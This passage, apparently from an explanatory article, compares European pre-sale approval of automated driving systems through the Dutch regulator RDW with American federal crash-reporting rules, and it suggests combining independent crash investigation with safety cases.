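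Prior approval demands more evidence at the start and lets an authority check a retrained network before it reaches customers. But the American system has made more evidence public. Teoh and colleagues could compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers only because federal rules required companies to report crashes. In Europe, Tesla's reports go to RDW, and ETSC warns that it is unclear who would investigate a fatal crash caused by a similar system there, or how other countries would learn of the findings. When a Swiss official asked who would analyse the data from countries that adopt the Dutch approval, RDW replied that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there.

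The two systems could be combined. Europe could keep its tests before sale while publishing crash reports and creating an independent investigator. American regulators could ask for a safety case before a company removes the driver.
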